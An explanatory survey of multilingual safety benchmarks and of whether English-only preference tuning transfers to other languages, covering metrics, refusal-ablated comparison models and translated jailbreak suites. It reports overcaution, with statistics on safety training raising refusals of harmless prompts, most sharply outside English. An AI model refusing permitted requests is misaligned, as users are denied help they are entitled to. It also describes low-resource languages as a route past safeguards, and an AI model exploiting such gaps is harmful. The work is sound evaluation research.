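# Multilingual safety and value benchmarks as tests of whether preference tuning transfers across languages

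## Preference tuning, transfer between languages, and the parts of a multilingual test

Multilingual safety benchmarks are sets of test prompts in several languages. Researchers use them to check whether a language model that refuses harmful requests in English also refuses them in Hausa or Thai, and whether it takes the same positions on moral questions in every language. There is good reason to doubt that models are this consistent, because developers teach them this behaviour largely with English examples, then release them to people who write in dozens of other languages.

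During pretraining, developers train a language model to predict the next word across a large body of text. The resulting model can continue a recipe or a threat equally well. It learns to behave like an assistant in later training, which includes preference tuning. Preference tuning trains the model to favour answers that people, or a model used in their place, preferred over other answers.

### How preference tuning works

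The longer-established method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fine-tune the model on example answers. Annotators then read pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and the developers train a second network, the reward model, to reproduce those choices. It learns by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_+) - r(x, y_-)\big)$$

Here r is the reward model's score, x the prompt, y₊ the answer the annotator preferred and y₋ the one the annotator rejected. The logistic function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and the loss shrinks as the preferred answer outscores the rejected one by a wider margin. In the last stage, the language model generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far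 from the starting model.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) calls this procedure complex and often unstable, and offers a shortcut. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_+) - h(y_-)]\big), \qquad \text{where } h(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

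Here, π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained assigns to answer y given prompt x, and θ stands for the weights that training adjusts. The reference π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before tuning, so h(y) measures how much tuning has raised or lowered the probability of y. Developers choose β, which controls how strongly the loss keeps the model close to the reference.

At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is about 0.69. With β at 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred answer and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss to about 0.63. Every update pushes the probabilities in that direction, most strongly for pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round.

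The formula doesn't refer to any language. If every pair in the data is English, the loss depends only on the probability of English text, and any change in the model's Thai answers happens because the model uses the same weights for Thai and English.

Supervised fine-tuning is simpler because it trains the model only to imitate good answers, with the loss −log π_θ(y₊|x). It can be hard to tell from the outside which method a developer used. Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, trained the same multilingual model both ways and tested it in six languages. Fine-tuning on preferred answers cut harmful output by 56.6 percent, and fine-tuning followed by DPO cut it by 54.7 percent.

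Unlike preference tuning, filters sit outside the model. A guard model is a separate classifier that reads prompts or answers and blocks unsafe ones. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, describes several guard models, including SEALGuard for Southeast Asian languages. A tester who sends prompts to a commercial service may be measuring such a filter as much as the preference tuning.

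### What might carry over

Lemofouet and colleagues call a model safe if it avoids harmful, illegal, toxic, dangerous or biased content while remaining useful. Harmlessness, the first half of that definition, is easy to achieve alone because a model can refuse every request. Researchers therefore also study over-refusal, which is refusing or hedging on a harmless request. A value stance is the position an answer takes on a question that people disagree about, such as whether grown children must support their parents. Unlike a harmlessness test, a test of value stance may have no wrong answers, only answers that fit one population better than another.

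Cross-lingual transfer occurs when training in one language changes a model's behaviour in another. Transfer is even if the change is the same size in every language on a stated scale. Much of the worry about uneven transfer concerns low-resource languages, which have little text available for training. In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) classify Russian, Italian and Turkish as high-resource and Hausa, Igbo, Maori and Urdu as low-resource. Urdu is low-resource despite having more speakers than Italian because the labels are based on the amount of text available.

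English-only tuning could reach other languages if a model handles an idea the same way in every language. There is decent evidence that models partly do. For Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in several languages and found that the same internal features for smallness and oppositeness were active. The model shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model did. This sharing does not depend on English being dominant. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that the middle layers were still the most multilingual in a small model trained on equal parts French, German, Arabic and Chinese. If every language uses the same representation of "poison", tuning that connects it to caution in English should produce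 caution in Arabic too.

Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, tested that prediction. They ran DPO on 24,576 English pairs, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation of a text, and then had the models continue toxic openings in 17 languages. For mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 46.8 to 3.9 percent. Some of its neurons both responded to toxic prompts and promoted toxic words in many languages, and English DPO reduced their activity. The drop in toxicity was smallest in Hindi, Korean and Czech. Li and colleagues suggest that mGPT represents these languages less like English because it was trained on less text in them.

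*When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) supports that explanation. The researchers followed EuroLLM, a European model, through 26 stages of its pretraining. They took the internal representation of a word such as "mill" from translations between some languages, inserted it while the model was translating "skirt" between others, and checked whether "mill" came out in the new target language. It often did, even early in pretraining. How well a language fitted the shared space depended on its share of the training text. For most of EuroLLM's pretraining, English made up half of the text, Spanish and French around 6 percent each, and Estonian and Finnish around 1 percent.

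Safety behaviour seems to follow the same pattern. According to *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability*, models' internal representations of harmful and harmless prompts are closer together in low-resource languages, which gives the models a weaker signal for when to refuse. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) reports that languages sharing more internal safety pathways with high-resource languages are safer to begin with, and lose more of that safety when researchers disable the shared pathways.

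The model matters as well as the language. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (Upadhyaya and Sikdar, 2026) compared the features that predict harmful or safe answers in three models with the features that mark the language of a prompt. In Llama and Qwen, the two sets pointed in similar directions, especially in the late layers where the safety signal was strongest, while in Gemma they stayed largely separate. Suppressing safety features could change the language of the answer as well as its harmfulness. Preference tuning might therefore transfer between languages more easily in a model like Gemma, but the study examined finished models and did not tune any of them in English alone to test this.

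The most discouraging result comes from Shen and colleagues, who did not rely on transfer from English at all. They translated the preference data, trained Llama 2 on the mixture with RLHF, and then gave the model harmful requests. In high-resource languages the harmful share of its on-topic answers fell from 77.4 to 66.0 percent. In low-resource languages it went from 80.4 to 78.0, hardly a change, although the training data now included those languages. They blame pretraining: tuning has little to work with where the model barely commands the language. (Machine translation of the training data into Igbo or Kamba may have played a part too.)

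Tuning a model in English reduces its toxic continuations in many languages, but apparently does not improve its refusal of harmful requests in them. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, treat this contrast as something the field has yet to explain.

### One prompt, from writing to score

A safety test may include a harmless prompt such as "How do I kill a program that has frozen on my laptop?" because a badly tuned model may refuse to answer when it sees the word "kill". The testers write the prompt in English and translate it, say into Thai. The two versions are called parallel prompts because they are matched item by item. The model may respond to each one by explaining how to close the program, refusing, or producing something irrelevant or incoherent, which counts as non-engagement. A grader, now usually another language model acting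 as a judge, sorts the answers into these classes.

One prompt shows little, so the testers repeat this for many. Suppose the judge model finds 5 refusals among 100 harmless English prompts and 14 among their Thai counterparts. The over-refusal rates are 5 and 14 percent, and the per-language gap for Thai, with English as the reference, is 9 percentage points. The testers follow the same steps for harmful prompts, but refusal is now the right answer, so they measure the unsafe-response rate, which is the share of harmful prompts that the model answers unsafely.

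Any of these steps can produce a gap between languages that the model did not cause. A translator may choose a Thai verb that applies only to living things, which makes the prompt sinister or absurd. The judge model may be less accurate in Thai than in English.

The grading criterion matters just as much. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) ran a test of this sort in English and five other languages, using harmless prompts that sound risky. A judge model compared each answer with one from a version of the same model without the safeguards and picked the more helpful. On two of the three prompt sets, the safeguarded model refused barely more often than the other version in most settings, yet the judge often picked the other version's answers, chiefly because they were more usable and covered more. These losses in helpfulness, most of which a count of refusals would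 have missed, were generally larger outside English.

### How the concern arose

Lemofouet and colleagues trace the early evidence of the problem to a 2023 study, which found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was far more likely to comply with harmful requests in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. Two suites of translated prompts, MultiJail and XSafety, appeared within months. *All Languages Matter* (2023), the XSafety paper, tested four widely used models and found all of them less safe in the other languages than in English. In January 2024, Shen and colleagues reported that 25 to 38 percent of GPT-4's on-topic answers to harmful requests were harmful in the low-resource languages they tested, compared with 0 to 2 percent in the high-resource ones. These early results led people to start testing, but they are weak evidence about current systems because developers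 have since replaced all of these models.

Most safety research still studied only English. Yong and colleagues gathered nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024 whose abstracts contained "safe" or "safety", discarded the 28 percent that were on other topics, and recorded which languages the rest studied. Among the 2024 papers, 118 covered English alone and 35 covered anything else. Chinese, the second most studied language, appeared about a tenth as often as English. Half of the English-only papers never named the language they studied, while every paper on other languages did.

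The review describes the imbalance as growing, which is true in absolute numbers but not as a proportion. English-only papers outnumbered the rest by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024, while their share fell from six out of seven to 77 percent. The count covers only the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, which the reviewers chose because they expected more linguistic diversity there than at the big machine-learning conferences. If they were right, the wider field is even more focused on English. Developers' reports suggest a similar imbalance. Of 24 highly ranked chat models with a published system report, 20 offered wide multilingual support, but only 5 of the reports described safety training and adversarial testing in several languages.

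### Three questions for a test

Testing whether the finished model is equally safe in every language takes only the model and a set of comparable prompts. Someone about to use it in Bengali needs to know the result for that language, because an average can hide a low score. Yong and colleagues re-examined the XSafety scores and found that ChatGPT had the best average harmlessness of the four models, 85.6 out of 100 over ten languages, but scored 62.6 in Bengali. PaLM-2, a Google model with a lower average of 82.2, scored at least 70.1 in every language.

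To test whether preference tuning transfers across languages, one needs to compare the model's scores in each language with and without the tuning. Yoon and colleagues criticize earlier evaluations that lack this comparison, because when a tuned model does worse in Korean, the cause may be the tuning or may be weaker Korean from the start. The comparison is available for Llama 2. The base model that Shen and colleagues used had similar rates of harmful responses in high-resource and low-resource languages, at 77.4 and 80.4 percent. Meta's chat version, tuned from the same base model, had rates of 35.6 and 57.0 percent, so the tuning worked less well in low-resource languages. Since Meta did not disclose which languages its safety data covered, the result cannot show how much of the improvement in other languages came from English.

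A model could pass a translated English test equally well in every language and still not behave as local people would want. Aakanksha and colleagues paid native speakers of eight languages to write harmful prompts and to label each harm "global", if people anywhere would recognise it, or "local", if recognising it takes knowledge of a culture or its history. About a third of the 7,419 prompts were local. One, in Filipino, asks why the Badjao should not be educated. The harm is clear to a reader who knows that the Philippine school system has excluded this indigenous group. A translated English test set is unlikely to contain such a prompt. For value stances, even the aim of equal scores across languages is doubtful, since a model that gives the same answer about family duty in every language may be giving most of its users an answer that reflects other people's values.

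## Comparing a model before and after tuning, and calculating the gap

Suppose a finished model answers 4 percent of harmful prompts unsafely in English and 16 percent in another language, X. The 12-point gap matters to anyone who uses the model in X, but preference tuning could have produced it in several ways or had no effect on it. The rates may have been 4 and 16 percent before tuning, and tuning changed neither. Both may have been 20 percent, in which case tuning did far more in English. Or X may have started at 40 percent and fallen further than English did. The finished model's scores are the same in all three cases, so they can't show how much of tuning's effect transferred to X without scores from before tuning.

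A model that can barely write a language before tuning can also look safer than it is, because it can't write dangerous answers in that language. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small Chinese model, on 500 harmful Hausa prompts before training it on any Hausa safety data. The model scored a perfect refusal rate, but the judge model rated 96.2 percent of its answers as low-quality Hausa, and the researchers found that it often hadn't engaged with the prompt at all.

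They then trained four versions of the model on Hausa safety data, and all four also scored 100 percent, the maximum. But supervised fine-tuning on 3,000 human-corrected examples raised refusals of harmless prompts from 9.6 to 40.5 percent, and raised the language quality of answers to harmful prompts from 0.02 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding DPO brought refusals of harmless prompts back down to 11 percent and language quality back to 0.02. Comparing only refusal rates on harmful prompts would have suggested that none of this training had any effect.

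### Choosing the earlier model

The base model straight from pretraining is an awkward baseline for measuring the effect of tuning, because it often ignores the request and continues the text in some other direction. Shen and colleagues compared the Llama 2 base model with Meta's chat version, counting harmful answers as a share of on-topic answers. That share fell steeply after tuning, especially in high-resource languages. But the base model had given on-topic answers to only 33 percent of the prompts in high-resource languages and 24.8 percent in low-resource ones, compared with 90.8 and 36.8 percent for the chat version.

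Multiplying the two rates gives the approximate share of all prompts that drew a harmful answer. That share rose from about 26 to 32 percent in high-resource languages and from 20 to 21 percent in low-resource ones. The chat model gave harmful answers less often when it followed a request, but it followed many more requests. Both ways of counting are valid, but a reader who sees only one could easily misjudge what tuning did.

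The model that has just finished supervised fine-tuning is a better starting point for studying preference tuning, since it can already follow instructions. Some developers release this version. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) compares the supervised checkpoint (a copy saved after supervised fine-tuning) of Apertus-8B, an open Swiss model, with the final release. On one set of harmful requests, the unsafe-response rate fell from 11.3 to 5.5 percent in English, while the average over 60 languages fell only from 10.6 to 10.3 percent. On a second set, the English rate fell from 8.9 to 5.0 percent and the average over 44 languages from 11.0 to 10.5 percent. The later training therefore roughly halved unsafe answers in English but barely changed the multilingual averages. This looks like a failure of transfer, but confirming that would require knowing which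 languages the later training used.

Researchers can settle that point by running the training themselves using only English. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) did this with DPO in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* and found that it was not enough to make models safe in other European languages, even for the same kinds of harm. Earlier English-only DPO against toxic continuations transferred much better.

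### The gap, the change and the difference between changes

Let U be the unsafe-response rate, with L for any language and E for English. The per-language gap in a single model is

$$G_L = U_L - U_E$$

The change that tuning produced in one language is

$$D_L = U_L^{\text{before}} - U_L^{\text{after}}$$

and the difference between the changes in that language and in English is

$$T_L = D_L - D_E = G_L^{\text{before}} - G_L^{\text{after}}$$

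A positive T means unsafe answers fell further in L than in English. Rearranging the terms gives the second equality, so T is also the amount by which the gap shrank. If T is zero, the rate of unsafe answers changed by the same number of percentage points in both languages.

In an invented example, tuning in English cuts unsafe answers from 20 to 4 percent in English and from 40 to 16 percent in language X. These are drops of 16 and 24 points, so T is 8, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 12. On this evidence, X gained more than English.

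If we divide the two rates instead of subtracting them, tuning helped less in X than in English. Unsafe answers were twice as common in X as in English before tuning and four times as common afterwards, because tuning removed 80 percent of them in English and 60 percent in X.

A third scale uses odds, the number of unsafe answers for each safe one. The odds fell from 20:80 to 4:96 in English, a factor of 6, and from 40:60 to 16:84 in X, a factor of 3.5. Statisticians usually take the natural logarithm of the odds, so that equal factors become equal differences. The log-odds fell by 1.79 in English and 1.25 in X, so X again improved less.

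| Scale | Fall in English | Fall in X | Final rate in X if transfer had been even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 16 | 24 | 24% |
| Share of unsafe answers removed | 80% | 60% | 8% |
| Log-odds | 1.79 | 1.25 | 10% |

The actual final rate in X was 16 percent, which is better than even transfer would produce on the first scale but worse than it would produce on the other two. A claim of "even transfer" is therefore meaningful only if it specifies the scale.

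Ratios also depend on whether one counts safe or unsafe answers. Safe answers rose from 80 to 96 percent in English, a factor of 1.2, and from 60 to 84 percent in X, a factor of 1.4. X therefore gained more by this count, although English gained more when counting unsafe answers. Log-odds avoid this problem because swapping "safe" and "unsafe" only reverses the sign.

Which scale to use depends on the question. Percentage points are the right scale for estimating how many dangerous answers will reach users, since each point is one more dangerous answer per hundred harmful requests. Log-odds are the more natural choice for finding out whether tuning had an equally strong effect in each language. If a model refuses when some internal score is high enough, and a logistic function turns that score into a probability, then raising the score by a given amount changes the log-odds by the same amount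 wherever the language started. This is an assumption about the model, similar to the one used in item response models.

The choice between percentage points and log-odds can also change how real results are interpreted. Neuwinger and colleagues trained the released Apertus-8B further on safety data in 44 languages, using supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO, and tested it on translated prompts. The average unsafe-response rate fell from 10.2 to 1.1 percent in the non-English training languages and from 11.0 to 2.3 percent in 16 languages absent from the training. These reductions are nearly equal in percentage points (9.1 and 8.7) but differ more in log-odds (2.3 and 1.7), and the final unsafe-response rate was about twice as high in the languages absent from the training.

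When two languages start from the same rate, all three scales give the same answer about which one improved more. In the Llama 2 comparison, the base model's rates were only 3 points apart, and high-resource languages gained more on every scale (42 points against 23, or 1.8 against 1.1 in log-odds). The scales are likely to give different answers when the starting rates are far apart, as they often are between English and a low-resource language. Readers can calculate any of these measures if a paper reports both languages' rates before and after tuning, but none of them if it reports only the gap after tuning.

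### Floors, worst languages and margins of error

An unsafe-response rate cannot fall below zero, so a language that starts near zero, as English usually does, can't improve by much in percentage points. Olmo-3-7B, an open American model, began with an unsafe-response rate of 1.3 percent in English and an average of 21.5 percent over 60 languages. After Neuwinger and colleagues gave it the same kind of safety training, the rates fell to 0.3 and 2.9 percent. The average improved by almost 19 points and English by one, but English could have improved by at most 1.3.

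Log-odds have no floor, but they turn small differences between rates near zero into large ones. The final English rate of 0.3 percent has a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.1 to 0.6 percent, and those limits correspond to falls in log-odds of 2.6 and 0.8. The average fell by about 2.2, so the data cannot show whether English gained more or less than the other languages. Harder English prompts would help more than any statistical repair, because they would move the starting rate further above zero.

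Olmo's average rate of unsafe answers fell to 2.9 percent, but its rate in Amharic rose from 5.8 to 23.1 percent, even though Amharic was one of the training languages. Before the training, Amharic had been among Olmo's safest languages, and Korean had been its least safe, at 38.6 percent. Olmo may at first have written Amharic too poorly to do harm, like the Hausa model, and the training may have made its answers coherent enough to count as unsafe. Whatever the cause, Amharic speakers would have been worse off with the tuned model. Reporting the worst language next to the average reveals such cases.

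Chance tends to inflate the worst-language score, because it is the highest of many noisy numbers. If a model's true unsafe-response rate were 5 percent in each of 59 languages, and testers used 200 prompts in each, the worst language would typically score about 9 percent. The worst language may also change after tuning. For Apertus, it was Amharic before tuning, at 31.8 percent, and Zulu afterwards, at 9.7 percent. Subtracting one from the other gives the change in the worst score but doesn't show how much the rate changed in either language.

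Confidence intervals for multilingual tests are easy to make too narrow, because versions of the same request are not independent. Neuwinger and colleagues turned 200 harmful requests into thousands of prompts by translating them and varying the details. If models readily refuse one of the original requests, they probably refuse most of its versions too. So the researchers drew original requests at random, with replacement, kept all the versions of each one together, and recalculated the scores. They did this 2,000 times and used the middle 95 percent of the results as the confidence interval.

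Most of the multilingual averages had intervals between 1.5 and 4 points wide, but the English-only estimates were much less certain. Llama-3.3-70B answered 13 percent of the original English requests unsafely (interval 8.5 to 18), compared with 5.3 percent of the translated ones (interval 4.5 to 6.1). This model was less safe in English, which is one more reason not to assume the direction of a gap. Every per-language gap is measured against English, so the uncertainty in the English figure, the largest in the table, affects all of them.

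For a larger version of Olmo, the rate of unsafe answers in English was zero, and its interval had zero width. The zero width is an artefact, because resampling 200 safe answers can never produce an unsafe one. A model with a true rate of 1.5 percent would still answer all 200 prompts safely about one time in twenty.

Comparing changes takes more data than comparing rates because the result depends on four uncertain numbers. In the invented example, with 200 prompts per language and the four rates treated as independent, X's 8-point advantage has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so the true difference could be zero. Using the same prompts throughout usually narrows this margin somewhat. With 1,000 prompts per language, the margin falls to about 5 points and the advantage is clear. But X's disadvantage in log-odds, 0.54 with a margin of 0.41, is then clear too, so more data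 doesn't resolve the disagreement between the two measures.

### Over-refusal as the other side of harmlessness

A model can lower its unsafe-response rate in a language by refusing more prompts of every kind. Olmo-3-7B did something like this. The supervised stage of safety training left its refusal rate on harmless English prompts at 10.3 percent but raised the average across 60 languages from 2.7 to 28.4 percent. DPO lowered that average only to 19.8 percent. Some of the new refusals may have been correct, because the harmless prompts were close copies of harmful ones with the dangerous words replaced, and human reviewers accepted only 65 percent of the "harmless" labels they checked. Even so, a test with only harmful prompts would have shown a large improvement outside English but not the increase in refusals of harmless prompts. After the same training, Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate on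 harmless prompts was 5.3 percent, close to its starting rate of 4.5 percent.

Measuring refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts also helps explain safety failures in low-resource languages. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports both kinds of refusal in 23 languages. In the low-resource ones, models refused 9.8 percent of the harmless prompts on average and often answered the harmful ones, so they were mostly answering regardless of the request rather than refusing at random.

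Refusals are still only the visible part of the price.

### Who pays more for safety?

In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon and colleagues tried to measure the full downside of safety training. For each of four open models (Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-72B, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B), they found a version with the refusal behaviour removed to stand in for the model before safety training. They compared the two versions in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai.

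With M₁ for the safeguarded model and M₀ for the version without safeguards, they define

$$\text{Safety Gain}_L = \text{Unsafe}(M_0, L) - \text{Unsafe}(M_1, L)$$

$$\text{Safety Cost}_L = P(M_0 \succ M_1 \mid L)$$

$$\text{Marginal Safety Cost}_L = \text{Safety Cost}_L - \text{Safety Cost}_{\text{English}}$$

Safety Gain is the change D defined earlier, measured on the harmful prompts in MultiJail, a translated suite. Safety Cost is the probability that a judge finds the answer without safeguards more helpful than the answer with them. Marginal Safety Cost compares that probability with the probability in English.

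To measure Safety Cost, they used harmless prompts that sound risky, since ordinary requests rarely trigger a model's safeguards. They drew 100 prompts from each of three English over-refusal sets and translated them with GPT-4o. XSTest uses misleading words and topics. OR-Bench contains harmless requests that look toxic, and OR-Bench-Hard is its most borderline subset. One of the hard prompts is a request for historical examples of homemade explosives and how people made them. Llama refused it, while the version without safeguards gave a short history.

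The researchers showed the judge model, GPT-5-mini, each pair of answers twice, once in each order. It chose among five verdicts, from "significantly better" for one side through a tie to "significantly better" for the other. The researchers turned the verdicts into numbers and averaged them, so the score is not a true probability. They treat the safeguarded model's win rate as one minus the Safety Cost, which works only if each side gets half of every tie. *CoArena* (2026), which describes a system for rating AI agents against each other, calls this the standard approximation. A Safety Cost of 50 is neutral, and a score below 50 means the judge preferred the safeguarded model.

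The table gives both measures in percentage points, averaged over the three sets for Safety Cost, with Qwen3's costs measured in its non-reasoning mode.

| Model | Safety Gain, English | Safety Gain, other five | Safety Cost, English | Safety Cost, other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 22.5 | 20.1 | 50.1 | 50.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 59.4 | 59.2 | 28.4 | 39.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 78.4 | 77.2 | 17.5 | 36.8 |
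| Qwen3-32B | 72.1 | 69.5 | 57.4 | 47.1 |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that non-English users consistently bear a higher Safety Cost. The results for two of the four models clearly support this. The Marginal Safety Cost averages 19.3 points for Gemma and 10.9 for Qwen2.5, and is positive in all five languages for both. It is close to zero for Llama and negative for Qwen3. With 300 prompts per language, chance can move a score by up to about 6 points either way, which is too little to explain the results for Gemma or Qwen3.

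Llama's near-zero result may not mean much, because removing its refusal behaviour seems to have worked only in part, which would leave the judge little difference to detect between the two versions. The Llama version without safeguards gave unsafe answers to about 30 percent of the harmful English prompts, compared with between 66 and 84 percent for the other three models without safeguards. On XSTest in English, the two Llama versions refused almost equally often.

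The word "cost" also overstates the result. Gemma's score is 36.8 outside English, so the judge still preferred the safeguarded model there, though less often than in English. It probably preferred that model because removing the refusal behaviour damaged the other one in other ways. Gemma's average on ordinary multilingual tasks dropped from 66.0 to 62.2. The difference between languages is therefore in how far the safeguarded model leads a somewhat damaged version of itself.

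That would invalidate the comparison if the damage were worse in English than in other languages. To check, the researchers repeated the comparison with 300 ordinary instructions that should not trigger any safeguards. The gap between English and the other languages was almost zero for Qwen2.5, at −0.1 points, and shrank to 6.2 for Gemma. So perhaps a third of Gemma's gap is unrelated to risky-sounding prompts, and the rest is probably due to them. Answer length also accounts for some of the gap. Without safeguards, Gemma wrote noticeably shorter answers in English but not in the other languages. When the researchers kept only pairs of similar length, Gemma's gap fell from 19.3 to 13.3 points and Qwen2.5's from 10.9 to 8.0.

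On OR-Bench-Hard, outright refusals account for most of the loss. The safeguards raised Gemma's refusals by 22 points in English and 53 in Vietnamese. On the other two sets, some of the losses other than refusals are slight. For example, both versions of Qwen2.5 gave a sound checklist for testing security cameras, and the judge slightly preferred the one from the version without safeguards because it had 14 items instead of 10. An average win rate makes it hard to distinguish a refusal from a shorter checklist, though they are very different losses to a user.

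The paper also describes a "double penalty", in which a language gets weaker protection at a higher cost, and reports it in most non-English languages. Using the paper's published rates, with Qwen3 in non-reasoning mode, 9 of the 20 model-language combinations meet this definition. In several of these, protection is weaker by only a point or two, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with 315 prompts. The higher cost is well supported for Gemma and Qwen2.5, but the weaker protection is not.

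The judge agrees fairly well with native speakers. One native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese compared about 100 pairs without seeing the judge's verdicts. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.66 in English, 0.63 in Korean and 0.65 in Chinese. When both the person and the judge picked a winner, they picked the same one 88 to 93 percent of the time, so most disagreements were about whether to call a tie. This evidence is limited because each of these languages had only one annotator, and Thai, Arabic and Vietnamese had none. A stronger judge, GPT-5.2, ranked the languages it rejudged in the same order and found slightly smaller gaps.

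### Two models that differ in 20,000 examples

A model with its refusals removed is only a stand-in for one that never had safety training, so Yoon and colleagues also trained two models to compare directly. Both started from Qwen3-8B-Base and were trained on the same 60,000 instruction examples, spread equally over the six languages. One received another 20,000 ordinary examples in the same mix of languages, and the other received 20,000 English safety examples. Any difference between the two models comes from that quarter of the data.

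The results conflict with the paper's headline. Safety Cost was 57.9 in English and averaged 41.6 in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai, with a maximum of 43.8 among those four. In this comparison, the safety training left English users worse off, but not users of the other four languages. Korean was excluded because the small models wrote it too badly to judge.

Yoon and colleagues attribute this to the choice of model family. They argue that Qwen3's safeguards tend not to activate outside English and so have little effect there. They note that the figure for the released Qwen3-32B is also higher in English (57.4) than on average in the same four languages (47.9). They meant the pair to check their method, and it offers some support, because English is above the four-language average under two quite different ways of obtaining a model without safeguards. The results differ for Chinese,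 which is 16.4 points below English in the trained pair but only 1.8 below it in the released model. Yoon and colleagues suspect that the developer gave the released model extra safety training in Chinese.

The explanation itself fits the evidence less well. If the safety training had no effect outside English, the two small models should have given equally helpful answers in other languages, and Safety Cost should have been about 50. It was 41.6, so the judge preferred the model with safety training. The mix of languages cannot account for that. The model without safety data was trained on about 13,300 examples in each language, while the other was trained on 30,000 in English and 10,000 in each of the other languages. Based on the amount of training data alone, the model without safety data should have done better in Thai and Arabic.

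The English safety examples apparently improved the answers in other languages. Some of the examples came from CoCoNot, a dataset that covers over-refusal as well as refusal, so they may have taught the model to answer risky-sounding questions properly. That would be beneficial cross-lingual transfer, but no one has tested this explanation.

The released Qwen3-32B also gives the explanation little support. Its safeguards lowered the unsafe-response rate by 72.1 points in English and by an average of 69.5 in the other five languages, leaving final rates of 6.7 and 7.0 percent. On the harmless prompts, they raised the refusal rate by 9.7 points in English and by an average of 7.3 in the other languages, though these figures come from the model's reasoning mode. A developer would hope for nearly equal protection with fewer needless refusals, and this result is hard to attribute to a filter that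 failed to switch on.

Both models in the pair were trained only with supervised fine-tuning, so comparing them doesn't measure the effect of preference tuning. The main comparison doesn't isolate that effect either, since a released model may have learned to refuse during supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning or both. To measure what preference tuning adds, a researcher would have to make two copies of one supervised model, tune one on English safety preferences and the other on English preferences unrelated to safety, and test both in every language on harmful and harmless prompts.

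## Translated prompt suites and what they find

If testers use different prompts in Thai and English, a worse score in Thai may only mean that the Thai prompts were harder to refuse. Parallel prompts remove that explanation, because the model receives the same request in every language. They also let testers compare languages one request at a time. For example, if a model refuses to write a phishing email in English but writes one in Gujarati, the topic can't explain the difference.

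The comparison is valid only if translation preserves the harm, tone and difficulty of each prompt, which is hard to do. A translator who replaces a drug's street name with its chemical name can make a dealer's question sound like a pharmacist's. A prompt that hides its purpose in a role-play may reveal it in translation and become easier to refuse. A garbled prompt may draw an irrelevant answer, which most graders won't count as unsafe, so bad translation can make a model look safer as well as more dangerous.

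Safety training can make a model unreliable for translating benchmarks. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reports that the developers of SafetyBench, a Chinese and English test, switched from ChatGPT to Baidu Translate because ChatGPT refused to translate unsafe content and sometimes altered unsafe answers. Another benchmark, LinguaSafe, initially had translation error rates of 71 percent in Bengali and 36 percent in Malay. After its developers refined the translations, the rates fell to 12 percent and 3 percent.

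Mustafa and Wu reviewed 37 benchmarks published between 2019 and 2026, 27 of them about safety, and call translation from English the dominant way of producing prompts. Only 2 of the 37 consist entirely of translations from English, while 8 consist entirely of text by native speakers, 2 are synthetic and 25 mix methods. But a mixed benchmark can be mostly translation. The mixed group includes PolyGuard, a collection of 1.91 million training examples that is 77 percent machine-translated, and MultiJail, whose non-English prompts are all translations. The two reviewers often disagreed on how to score the origin of the text (kappa 0.21) and tightened their definitions afterwards. In the final scores, 7 of the 27 safety benchmarks consist substantially of text that originated in the languages they test.

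### Where the prompts come from

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, built MultiJail from 315 English prompts. They took 15 from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 300 from the opening lines of conversations in which people had tried to make an Anthropic model misbehave. Native speakers translated the prompts into nine languages. A second group checked a random sample, aiming for a pass rate above 97 percent, but later checks still found errors.

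Most of XSafety started in Chinese, which is unusual for a multilingual suite. *All Languages Matter* describes 14 categories of 200 prompts each, 13 from a Chinese benchmark and one from an English one. The researchers first removed prompts tied to China, such as a question about migrants and crime around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou. They then translated the rest with Google Translate and had professional translators proofread the results twice. The proofreaders changed 15.5 percent of the translations in the first round and 3.4 percent in the second. They could also rewrite a prompt whose harm made no sense in the target culture, so some prompts are no longer strictly parallel across languages.

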